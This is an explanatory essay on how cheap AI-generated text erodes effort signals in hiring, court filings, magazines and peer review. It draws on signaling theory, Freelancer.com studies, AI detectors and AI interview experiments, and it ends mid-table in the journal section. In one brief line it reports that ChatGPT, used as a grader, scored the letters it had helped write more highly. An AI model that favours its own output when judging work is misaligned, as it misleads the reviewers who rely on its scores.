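# What happens to review when AI both writes and judges the same work

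## What did the effort of writing tell a reviewer?

Courts, scholarly journals and employers make many of their decisions by examining work that people send them. Any body that does this can be called a review institution. A judge reads a complaint and decides whether the case can go forward and, eventually, who wins. A journal editor reads a manuscript and either rejects it at once (a desk rejection) or asks other researchers to review it before deciding whether to publish. An employer reads applications and picks people to interview, then to hire. University admissions offices and magazines that buy short stories work similarly.

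These reviewers cannot directly observe what they most want to know. The judge did not see the plaintiff lose the job. The editor has to infer from a written account how carefully somebody ran an experiment. The employer has a résumé and a letter, and wants to know how well the person will be doing the work two years from now. The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, likened hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits before finding out what the worker can do.

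A reviewer can narrow this gap by verification, which means checking the substance of a submission, for example by looking up the cited cases, rerunning the analysis, or giving the applicant a test. Verification is slow, and the reviewer has to do the work. It is quicker to rely on a signal, something the reviewer can observe that indicates a quality the reviewer can't. A reviewer might take a tidy reference list as a signal of careful scholarship instead of pulling the references and reading them. A good signal is attractive because the sender has done most of the work before the reviewer opens the file, and reviewer capacity (the total time and attention that qualified reviewers supply) is nearly always short.

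A reviewer may be judging the writing itself or treating it as a sign of something else, depending on what the reviewer needs to know. A well-written letter from someone applying to write advertisements is a sample of the work itself, provided the applicant wrote it. If the job is wiring houses, the letter is at best a hint that the applicant is careful.

### Length, polish and tailoring

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the academic paper a "proof of work", a computing term for evidence that someone has spent real effort. He argues that reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. He deliberately cites no sources and offers the claim as an argument, but experiments support much of it.

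Length can raise a reviewer's opinion of a text even when it adds nothing useful. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomized trial in which researchers padded reviews of scientific papers with material of no value and asked people to rate them. The padded reviews averaged 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Padding influenced experienced reviewers about as much as anyone else.

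Polished writing can also raise reviewers' opinion of the work. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, had 30 economists judge papers by PhD students, some in the original and some after a language edit. No economist saw both versions of the same paper. In an early draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022), the edited papers were rated 0.2 standard deviations higher in overall quality and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be accepted to a conference, although the research was the same. Two of the three authors work for Write Limited, so they had some interest in the result. In hiring, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023), in *Costly mistakes*, ran a scenario experiment with 445 recruiters and found that a résumé full of spelling errors cut the chance of an interview by 18.5 percentage points. About half of that penalty came from what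 recruiters inferred about the applicant, including how conscientious they were.

The third shortcut is tailoring. A letter that addresses the details of a particular job suggests that the applicant read the advertisement and has something relevant to offer. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that, before language models spread, employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay more for applicants who wrote such letters.

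If careful people usually write carefully, it is reasonable, not lazy, for reviewers to guess how careful an author was from the writing. The question is what keeps careless people from writing carefully too.

### Spence's model

Spence's answer was based on cost. His model has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Workers can acquire education, which in the model teaches them nothing useful for the job. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, where cost includes money, time and unpleasantness.

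Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least *y\** of education are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Reaching *y\** then raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker *y\**, which is more than the raise if *y\** is above 1. It costs a more productive worker *y\**/2, which is less than the raise if *y\** is below 2. So if *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much education, and the employer's later experience confirms the original belief.

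Economists call it separation when strong and weak senders behave differently, so that a reviewer can tell them apart. The opposite is pooling, where both behave alike and the reviewer learns nothing. Separation requires the signal to be harder for weak senders to produce than for strong ones. If it is equally hard for everyone, everyone faces the same choice and makes the same decision. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* takes the same rule from evolutionary theory, where a signal survives only if it is harder on fakers than on honest senders. A signal that works for this reason is called a costly signal.

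Spence called the cost difference necessary but not sufficient for a signal to work. In his example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit would cost too little to deter the less productive workers, and three would cost too much to be worthwhile for the more productive ones. The signal would fail even though the more productive workers would pay half as much as the others for the same education.

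### A letter that costs 20 or 60

The same reasoning applies to a job letter. Suppose any applicant would put in up to 50 units of effort to be taken for a strong one. A tailored letter takes a strong applicant 20 units. It takes a weak applicant 60, because they have less relevant experience to draw on and need more time to make the letter convincing. Now suppose an AI system reduces the effort to 1 unit for the strong applicant and 2 for the weak one.

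| Applicant | Cost without AI | Net gain from writing | Cost with AI | Net gain from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | +30 | 1 | +49 |
| Weak | 60 | −10 | 2 | +48 |

Without AI, only strong applicants write letters, so a good letter always comes from a strong applicant. When everyone writes with AI, and 30% of applicants are strong, an applicant with a good letter has a 30% chance of being strong, which is what the employer would have guessed before reading it.

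Writing still takes the weak applicant twice as much effort as the strong one, but this difference no longer helps the employer tell them apart. The prize of 50 used to be worth the effort only for the strong applicant, and now it is worth it for both. The employer could ask for more pages, but when extra pages take almost no effort, applicants will mostly generate them.

Once employers realize that everyone writes a letter, they can't be sure that someone who sends one is strong, so a letter is no longer worth the 50 in the table. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the employer's belief that the applicant is strong, a letter is now worth 30% of 50, or 15. That is still far more than 1 or 2. And if employers assume that anyone who sends no letter is weak, everyone has reason to send one. In 1973, Spence described how a job requirement can persist in this way, with everyone rationally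 meeting it, even though it conveys no information.

Real signals were less reliable than the one in the example. Some strong applicants write badly, and a brilliant engineer working in a third language may find the letter harder than a mediocre native speaker does. That engineer simply benefits when writing becomes easier. Court filings fit Spence's condition even less well. A civil complaint in a US federal court has to state a basis for the court's jurisdiction, a legal theory and enough facts to make the claim plausible. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, consider this prohibitively hard for most people without a lawyer (pro se litigants). But it is presumably about as hard for those with a good case as for those with a bad one. So the effort probably indicated persistence more than merit, and served mainly as a barrier.

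Pooling isn't always complete after AI arrives, either. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. After the release of ChatGPT, the essays improved sharply in grammar, style and clarity but only modestly in substance, about as one would expect if polish no longer indicated what it used to. Yet admissions officers could partly tell which essays were AI-written. Shown one AI essay and one human essay, they would tell them apart correctly about 70% of the time. Applicants with AI-written essays were also admitted somewhat less often than comparable applicants without them, though some of that penalty may reflect the program's ban on AI use. Still, the letter example assumes that an AI letter looks just like a handmade one, and the AI essays in this program often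 looked different from human ones.

### Volume

Cheap text also does something quite separate from this loss of information, which is to increase the amount of it.

Suppose 100 people apply for a post and 30 of them are strong. If only the strong applicants write tailored letters, an employer who interviews a letter writer finds a strong candidate on the first try. If everybody writes one, finding a strong candidate takes a little over three interviews on average, because the employer can no longer use the letters to identify strong applicants. This happens even though the number of applicants hasn't changed.

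Now suppose that applying takes almost no effort, so people apply to five times as many jobs. The employer has 500 applications to read, 30% of them still from strong candidates, and each letter is as uninformative as before. Hiring more readers would help the employer get through the applications, but those readers would learn no more from the letters about who is strong. Volume can also rise without letters becoming less informative, as may happen when an online form saves applicants a trip to the post office.

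In practice, each problem makes the other worse. A reviewer with less time per submission relies more on length and polish, even though they are no longer very informative.

### Clarkesworld

An early case came from *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that pays for short stories and takes submissions from anyone. In *A Concerning Trend*, its editor, Clarke (2023), wrote that since the start of the pandemic he had been seeing submissions from people who sincerely wanted to be published but didn't want to do the work. Until late 2022, nearly all of them were plagiarists, and they were few enough to be only a nuisance. Then ChatGPT came out, and by the middle of February 2023, 38% of the month's submissions had ended in a ban. On February 20, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and Clarke closed submissions.

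By then *Clarkesworld* had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). The magazine normally got about 1,100 a month, as Quartz reported, so human writers were sending roughly as many as usual and the machine-written stories were extra. Clarke expected double the usual number by the end of the month. Shah and Levy write of five times the typical count, which Clarke's figures don't support. *Asimov's*, another science-fiction magazine, received 1,149 stories in December 2023, and AI had generated at least 294 of them, according to Locus' *Year-in-Review* (2024).

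The magazine was overwhelmed mostly by the volume of submissions. Clarke said the generated stories were very poor and anyone who read one could tell. But he had also lost some information, because after ChatGPT he could infer very little from the existence of a story. Before then, a finished story was decent evidence that somebody cared enough to write it, and the effort this took had screened out most of the people he was complaining about without any work by editors.

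The information problem has grown since. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions for the year, excluding those that led to bans. He reports a rise of roughly 130 a month in "suspicious" stories, which he thinks a model may have helped to write or translate, though he can't be sure. None of them came close to publication. The magazine's final test, an editor reading the story, still works because reading a story is enough, or nearly enough, to verify its quality. A hiring manager can't verify an applicant's ability just by reading a cover letter.

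*Clarkesworld* could also close submissions for about three weeks and rebuild. Federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, as Shah and Levy point out, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

### AI on both sides

The obvious response to too much AI-written text is to have AI read it. Two-sided AI use means that AI helps both to produce a submission and to judge it. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review scholarly papers, and proposes that human reviewers ignore the prose altogether.

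Clarke has automated only part of the review. Since March 2023 an automated check has moved suspicious stories into a separate queue, and he reads every one of them himself. "I would never trust an algorithm to make a final assessment," he writes. By his account, the check doesn't save time overall. It keeps the suspicious stories away from the rest of his team but takes up his own time.

An AI reviewer can help handle the volume of submissions. It can also replace the information that the effort of writing used to provide if it verifies the work by looking up the references and rerunning the numbers. If it only grades the prose, it works faster than a human reviewer but relies on the same unreliable signal.

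### How AI detectors work

Nearly every figure for how much AI text a court or journal receives comes from an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The simplest detectors in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) use a language model to measure how probable a text's words are, and classify very predictable text as AI-written. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are neural networks trained on large numbers of human and AI examples. Both kinds examine only the finished text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that even the best possible detector must sometimes be wrong if some texts could have come from either source. Schnell considers a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays were AI-written, it would flag 95 of those and 495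 human ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. Counting the flagged essays would give an AI share of 5.9% when the true share is 1%. If half the essays were AI-written, the detector would flag exactly half, but only because the 250 human essays it wrongly flagged happened to offset the 250 AI essays it missed.

Detectors are much better than in 2023, when seven popular ones wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays in a set by non-native English speakers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts and caught about 97% of fully AI-generated ones. (One of the paper's authors works at Pangram.) A simple way to check for false alarms is to run the detector on text from before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues found virtually no flagged essays in those years,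 and Shah and Levy found one flagged complaint in 800. A more thorough approach is to estimate a detector's errors and correct the count for them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this and estimated that 24% of webpages were AI-generated in August 2026.

For anyone counting AI use, missed cases are now the bigger worry. AI polishing of human ideas is much harder to spot. In a smaller sample, the best model that Desai and colleagues tested recognized the AI prose in 81% of such texts. People also disagree on what should count. One of the benchmarks in that study treats a text as AI prose after edits to a median of 2% of its words, while Pangram's threshold is much higher. So most counts of AI use are probably too low, and counts from different detectors may not measure the same thing. Isley and colleagues report that 56% of applicants in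 2025 sent at least one essay that was mainly AI-written. That figure leaves out anyone who only had AI rework a paragraph or two, which the program also forbade.

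## What happened to hiring when application letters became cheap?

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. The company keeps unusually complete records of what each applicant wrote, how long they spent on it, who got the job and how the employer rated the work. In April 2023 it launched an AI writing tool and logged every click on it, so researchers can tell who used the tool without an AI detector.

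Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of $30 to $250.

### What tailoring was worth

To measure tailoring, the researchers used a language model (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) to score each letter against its job post on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions cover tailoring, such as whether the worker has clearly read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. Four cover general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The total score, from 0 to 18, is 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points). If a letter is more than 96% identical to another by the same worker, its tailoring points drop to zero. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

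The study measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and sending the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, for a letter of about 89 words, so even then a letter signaled only a little effort.

Employers still valued tailored letters. Among applicants for the same job, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, after controlling for price, reputation, country and time of arrival. The average asking price was $149. When Galdin and Silbert split the score into two parts, the questions about tailoring were worth about $27 on this measure and those about general quality less than $7.

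This fits Spence's account of a costly signal fairly well. The same worker wrote a more tailored letter when they spent longer on it. Among workers who were hired, those with more tailored letters more often finished the job with a five-star rating, and controlling for time spent on the letter shrank that link by about 41%. So a good part of what employers learned from the letter was that the applicant had put effort into it.

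Here is what the records show before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

| Measured on Freelancer.com | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at | 12 | 17 |
| Average score of a letter (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equivalent to one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut equivalent to one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |
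| Extra chance of a five-star result with one standard deviation more tailoring | 5 percentage points | none |

(The last four rows use jobs posted after late March 2024, when employers had had time to adjust.)

Scores for how tailored the letters were became more spread out, because some workers used AI heavily and others didn't. Letters written with the site's own tool averaged 11.9, a score that few people had reached by hand. Employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Among workers who used the site's tool, those who spent longer on an application had slightly less tailored letters. Diligent workers were still better workers, since time spent predicted a five-star result about as well as before.

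These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed over the same years. For example, the share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. The timing still points to AI, though. Until late 2022, three extra points on the score were associated with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site launched its own tool.

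### The simulated market

These results don't show how able the workers hired instead were, because the site has no record of workers' actual ability. Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate this.

In their model, each worker knows their own ability and their cost of doing a job. They choose a price and how much effort to put into the letter, and that effort is easier for more able workers. The letter's tailoring score depends on effort and some luck. The employer sees the score, the price, and details such as reputation and country, then hires whoever looks like the best value, or nobody. The researchers fitted this model to data from before ChatGPT, inferring the abilities and costs that would explain the prices and effort workers chose. Then they removed the letters from the model and let workers set prices again.

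In the simulated market without letters, employers hire workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, and the share of jobs that get filled falls by 1.5%. This is partly because employers know less about applicants, and partly because applicants have to compete on price and more able workers tend to have higher costs. Able workers with high costs do worst, with 24% fewer hires, while high-cost workers with low ability do best, with 39% more, although from a low base.

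Employers end up about as well off as before, because they get weaker workers but pay them less. Workers as a group lose about 4% of their surplus (what they earn beyond what the work costs them), and the market as a whole loses about 1%.

These numbers describe a simulation in which letters are completely uninformative, not what has happened in hiring. Real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring more than half the weight they used to. "Ability" is also an estimate, based on prices and time spent on letters. It does predict five-star ratings, but a good programmer who rushes applications would tend to count as a weak one. Press coverage has sometimes missed the distinction between simulated and actual results. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* reports that research on tens of thousands of applications shows lower hiring rates and lower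 starting wages, which seems to refer to this simulation.

### A writing tool that only some workers had

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website under conditions closer to an experiment. Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer without warning on April 19, 2023, and only for workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more. One click produced a letter tailored to the job. Employers couldn't see who had access to the tool or who had used it.

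This allows a difference-in-differences comparison. The researchers measured how much the letters of workers with access changed after the launch, and subtracted the change among workers without access. The subtraction cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slow month for jobs, but not anything that affected them differently at about the same time. GPT-4 is an obvious possibility, because OpenAI had released it a month earlier and paying members may have been quicker to start using it. Cui and colleagues assume that its effect had stabilized within that month.

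Their measure of tailoring is simpler than the nine-question score and compares the distinctive words in the letter with those in the job post. By this measure, access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers who used to write generic letters improved the most.

Access raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by about 5%, from a base of 7.4%. But in the November 2026 revision of the paper, the authors call this finding suggestive and not robust, because fairly small differences between the two groups' existing trends could explain it. The gain in tailoring holds up under the same test.

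The effect on the market as a whole was clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These results compare all applications before and after the launch, so GPT-4 may also have contributed to the change. Employers with hiring experience on the site reduced their reliance on tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% for newcomers.

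Employers also gave less weight to tailoring in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, but workers who wrote careful letters by hand presumably got less credit too, because employers usually couldn't be sure how a letter was written.

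Employers turned to the record of past work. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, which agrees with the rise from $28 to $46 in the table above. This seems sensible because reviews are harder to fake than letters, but it is worse for workers who have no reviews yet. It may also help employers less than they hope. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other visible facts about a worker account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

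Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed over the five months or so after the launch. That is hard to reconcile with the predicted 5% fall in wages, though five months isn't long and letters hadn't become worthless. Jobs could still have moved from abler workers to less able ones, as also predicted, because that can happen without changing the totals.

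Most workers sent what the tool gave them, more than three-quarters of them within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. People probably spend longer on applications for the jobs that suit them best, so the editing itself may not have caused the increase. If editing did help, it can't have been by making letters more tailored, since the tool's letters that workers spent longer on had lower tailoring scores. Perhaps employers notice something in an edited letter that these scores don't capture.

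### Better letters, no more interviews

Both of these papers rely on freelance coding, which is an unusual part of the labor market. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues looked at ordinary entry-level jobs. They recruited 137 students from Tilburg and Utrecht universities in spring 2024 and had them write cover letters for real job descriptions at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half were allowed to use ChatGPT, and 18% of the others tried to use it anyway. Two recruiters from the company concerned, who didn't know about the experiment, graded each letter. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the paper in February 2026.

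Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. But the recruiters were no more inclined to interview people in that group.

The reason seems to be that ChatGPT mostly improved the opening and closing, while the recruiters' interest in an interview depended mainly on how clear the letter was and how well it explained the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT cut language errors by 39% but used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall. Most students asked it for help with the motivation section, but that section improved little.

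The experiment had only 137 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. It also measured a recruiter's rating on a five-point scale, not actual invitations. The students had GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, which is very weak by today's standards. A current model that interviewed the student first might well write a convincing paragraph about motivation, which would help that student at least until everyone else's letter had one too.

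In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Those who were told which letters had involved ChatGPT rated the best human-written letters higher and were keener to interview those applicants. So recruiters still value a good letter if they know a person wrote it. Without being told, they could identify the AI-assisted letters no better than chance, whereas the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did somewhat better. Using a model, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate the resulting loss from worse matches between workers and firms at up to 0.8%. This is close to the 1% from the Freelancer.com simulation, which used a quite different model. Both results suggest that the overall loss is small and that the main effect is on who gets the job.

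### More applications and more screening

The typical job on Freelancer.com drew twice as many applications after ChatGPT, but employers looked at only about five more of them. The site limits how many applications a worker can send each month, so other places may have seen larger increases. LinkedIn reported 45% more applications in 2025 than the year before, according to *New York Times* figures cited by Cui and colleagues. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), one opening for a junior front-end engineer drew 34,493 applications.

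Employers use software to screen applications because nobody would read 34,493 of them. According to Hospitality Net, a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management found that over half of organizations were recruiting with AI in 2025. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar share for US firms and 94% to 98% for the Fortune 500. Definitions of AI use vary a lot, and some of the higher figures probably include fairly simple filters. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 75% of 1,919 respondents reported that AI had evaluated them before. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may apply for more jobs online than most people do.

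Most hiring software so far has scored documents the recruiter already has. This helps recruiters handle the volume but doesn't recover the lost information. Such scoring may also favor the wrong people. When the Tilburg team had ChatGPT grade the letters, it gave higher marks to the ones it had helped write.

### When AI asks the questions

AI can also collect information that wasn't in the application. The largest test of this is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), conducted with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. It covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed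 every interview, including those the AI conducted, along with a standardized test, and decided whom to hire.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Most of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do no better than people.

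With AI interviews, the number of hires still at work after a month rose by more than the number of offers, and Jabarian and Henkel found that the people hired were no less productive. This suggests that recruiters weren't letting more people through just because the AI interviews made everyone sound better, since more of the new hires would then have quit or done badly. Jabarian and Henkel think the advantage is consistency. Human interviewers differ from one another and from one day to the next, while the AI covered the same topics each time and still followed up on applicants' answers.

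AI interviews didn't save work at every stage. About 7% of them had technical problems, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review the notes from them, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports. The evidence also comes from one firm, one country and one kind of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out.

This experiment compares AI interviews with human interviews. Aka and colleagues tested what an AI interview adds to application documents, which is more relevant to the problem that letters are now easy to produce. They advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI system, which 1,108 completed. Some recruiters then drew up shortlists using résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't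 know which group a candidate came from interviewed everyone on both shortlists. Of the candidates picked with the help of the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those picked without it.

The job with 34,493 applicants was a second experiment, in which the AI interview was part of the normal hiring process for a random group. The difference there was 20 percentage points, but the standard error was nearly 12, so the result is weak evidence on its own. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interview system.

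It is fairly clear that the report helped because it checked whether applicants had the skills they claimed. About 21% of the people who completed the interview for that job had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, but showed no sign of having it. An independent expert reviewed 60 of the recordings and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a skill was there. Letters never offered this kind of verification, and AI interviews make it cheap enough to do for a thousand applicants instead of five. Applicants can also try to get AI help during an interview, and micro1's report includes an automated proctoring score. None of these experiments shows how well such interviews will work once cheating tools are common.

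### Who pays for the interview

The firm no longer needs a recruiter for each first interview, but the interviews still take up applicants' time. In the experiment with four jobs, those 1,108 interviews took applicants between 550 and 740 hours in total. About three-quarters of the people invited never finished the interview.

Five months later, people who had completed the half-hour interview were more likely to have a new job than people who hadn't (21% to 23% against 16%), even if they had failed it. Completing it seems to show how seriously someone is looking for work, much more than how skilled they are. In a way, half an hour of talking now gives employers some of the evidence of effort that a minute and a half of typing used to give.

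Some applicants who drop out are people the employer would have wanted. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US tech jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Having to record answers alone cut the share who continued by 53%. A live online interview with a person cut it by 20%, although that group had only 94 people. The recorded format also put off the best-qualified applicants, and women somewhat more than men. A separate survey experiment suggested that people saw recorded interviews as less fair and assumed they had more competition.

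Yet the same study suggests that the recordings are useful. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both scored them, and the AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later. The recruiters' scores drifted during the day and depended heavily on the answer to the first question. The share of women on shortlists based on the AI's scores was also over 10 percentage points higher. But the applications date from 2024, and someone recording answers alone today could read out something a model had written, so the advantage may not last.

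In the Philippines, by contrast, 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). This doesn't really conflict with the other result, because these applicants were choosing between two interviews rather than between an interview and none, and their AI conversed with them.

Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick the AI interviewer, so an employer could treat that choice as a bad sign. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the same experiment to model what happens when employers take the choice into account. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, strong applicants gain and weak ones end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

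### Weak writers with real skill

People who can do the job but can't write well about it should gain the most when application letters become easy to write. There is decent evidence that such people existed and that employers were overlooking them. In 2021, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave randomly chosen job seekers on an online freelance platform a tool that corrected their spelling and grammar. Most were not native English speakers. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, the job seekers given the tool were hired more often, and their employers were no less satisfied.

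Before ChatGPT, employers still took good writing at face value. The AI Bid Writer and the Tilburg experiment both helped the weakest writers most, but neither produced solid evidence of extra interviews. A skilled person who writes badly can now send a good letter, but it doesn't help them much because everyone else can too.

How skilled applicants fare depends mostly on what the employer uses in place of the letter. If employers rely on reputation, a skilled freelancer with fifty good reviews does very well, but a skilled newcomer may be worse off than before, because a careful letter used to be one of the few ways to stand out. An AI interview gives the newcomer a real chance. Recruiters who saw Aka and colleagues' interview reports chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger demonstrated skills, and those people did better in the final interview. In older data from the same platform,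 the reports also improved predictions about twice as much for junior candidates as for experienced ones.

AI interviews disadvantage applicants who claimed skills they don't have, which seems fine, and applicants who can't or won't sit through the interviews, which is harder to defend. Asking for one interview of 30 to 40 minutes is reasonable, but someone who applies for 50 jobs that all require one would spend 25 to 33 hours being interviewed.

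## What happened to journals and conferences when authors and reviewers both took up AI?

Peer review can check the substance of a paper however good the prose sounds, much as an employer who no longer trusts application letters can set a test or hold an interview. It depends on enough people being willing to do the reading. Reviewers are usually unpaid and usually anonymous to authors, and both groups now use AI.

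### More papers, about as many reviews

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gathers recent figures from two of the largest publishers and from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives figures for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In computer science, conferences review papers much as journals do.

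| Where | Submissions | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | more than 4.2 million (2025) | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 3.1 million (2025) | more than 30% |
| arXiv | 284,486 (2025) | 14% |
| AAAI conference | nearly 29,000 (2026 edition) | about 100% |

For comparison, the number of published papers grew by roughly 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Growth also seems to be speeding up. Journals that use ScholarOne, a widely used system for handling manuscripts, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. These numbers come from *Is Growth Always Good News?* by Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne for its owner, Silverchair.

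A count of submissions isn't a count of papers, though. Authors turned down by one journal generally try another, and each attempt counts again. Suppose journals accept 30% of what they receive and authors keep trying until one says yes. The average paper then takes 3.3 submissions. If the acceptance rate falls to 25%, it takes 4, so submissions rise by 20% although nobody has written an extra paper. Real authors often give up sooner, which makes the effect smaller. Still, the arXiv figure is probably a better guide to how many more papers people are writing, since authors don't have to post a paper again each time a journal rejects it. (arXiv covers only some fields, and it tightened its rules for certain kinds of paper late in 2025.)

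Reviewers haven't kept up. Researchers accepted 43% of the review invitations sent through ScholarOne in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarizes a Silverchair report. American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* notes that editors now send 4.5 invitations for each reviewer they get, up from 2.3 in 2018. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer.

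Researchers now accept a smaller share of review invitations, partly because editors send more of them. Invitations slightly more than doubled while the acceptance rate roughly halved, so researchers agreed to about as many reviews in total as before, even as submissions climbed. The pool of reviewers grew by 54% over the same years, so the average person in it now agrees to about a third fewer reviews.

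Editors have coped largely by rejecting more papers themselves. Dahl reports that desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions grew by 43%. Editors made 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up* (2025) estimates that a desk rejection costs a publisher $20 and a rejection after review costs $100. These are guesses, and the author suspects they are too low. At those prices, another five million junk manuscripts a year would cost $100 million if editors desk-rejected them all, but $500 million if they all went to reviewers first. The added cost therefore depends heavily on whether editors can still spot weak papers quickly.

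### The records of one journal

The best evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal whose editors analyzed their own files. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran each submission's abstract through the detector Pangram, which estimated how much of the writing was AI's, from 0% to 100%.

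A check of 230 full manuscripts showed that a high AI score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout. But some papers with human-looking abstracts had a lot of AI text further in, so abstract scores miss some AI text. The scores also don't measure AI use for analysis or ideas. The editors used AI for coding, outlining and phrasing in their own article, then revised it heavily, and it scored 8.8%.

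Submissions rose by 42% from the period between January 2022 and November 2023 to the same period two years later. The article calls the first period "before ChatGPT", but the printed dates include almost a year when ChatGPT was already available. Unless the dates are a misprint, the rise since ChatGPT's release may be larger than 42%. By February 2026, more than half of submissions showed some AI writing, and the number showing none had fallen.

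The prose became harder to read. The editors measured this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. The average score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Papers with more AI writing scored lower. They also had more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", though they used less passive voice and were more specific.

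Papers with a lot of AI writing also did worse with editors. These are the results for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
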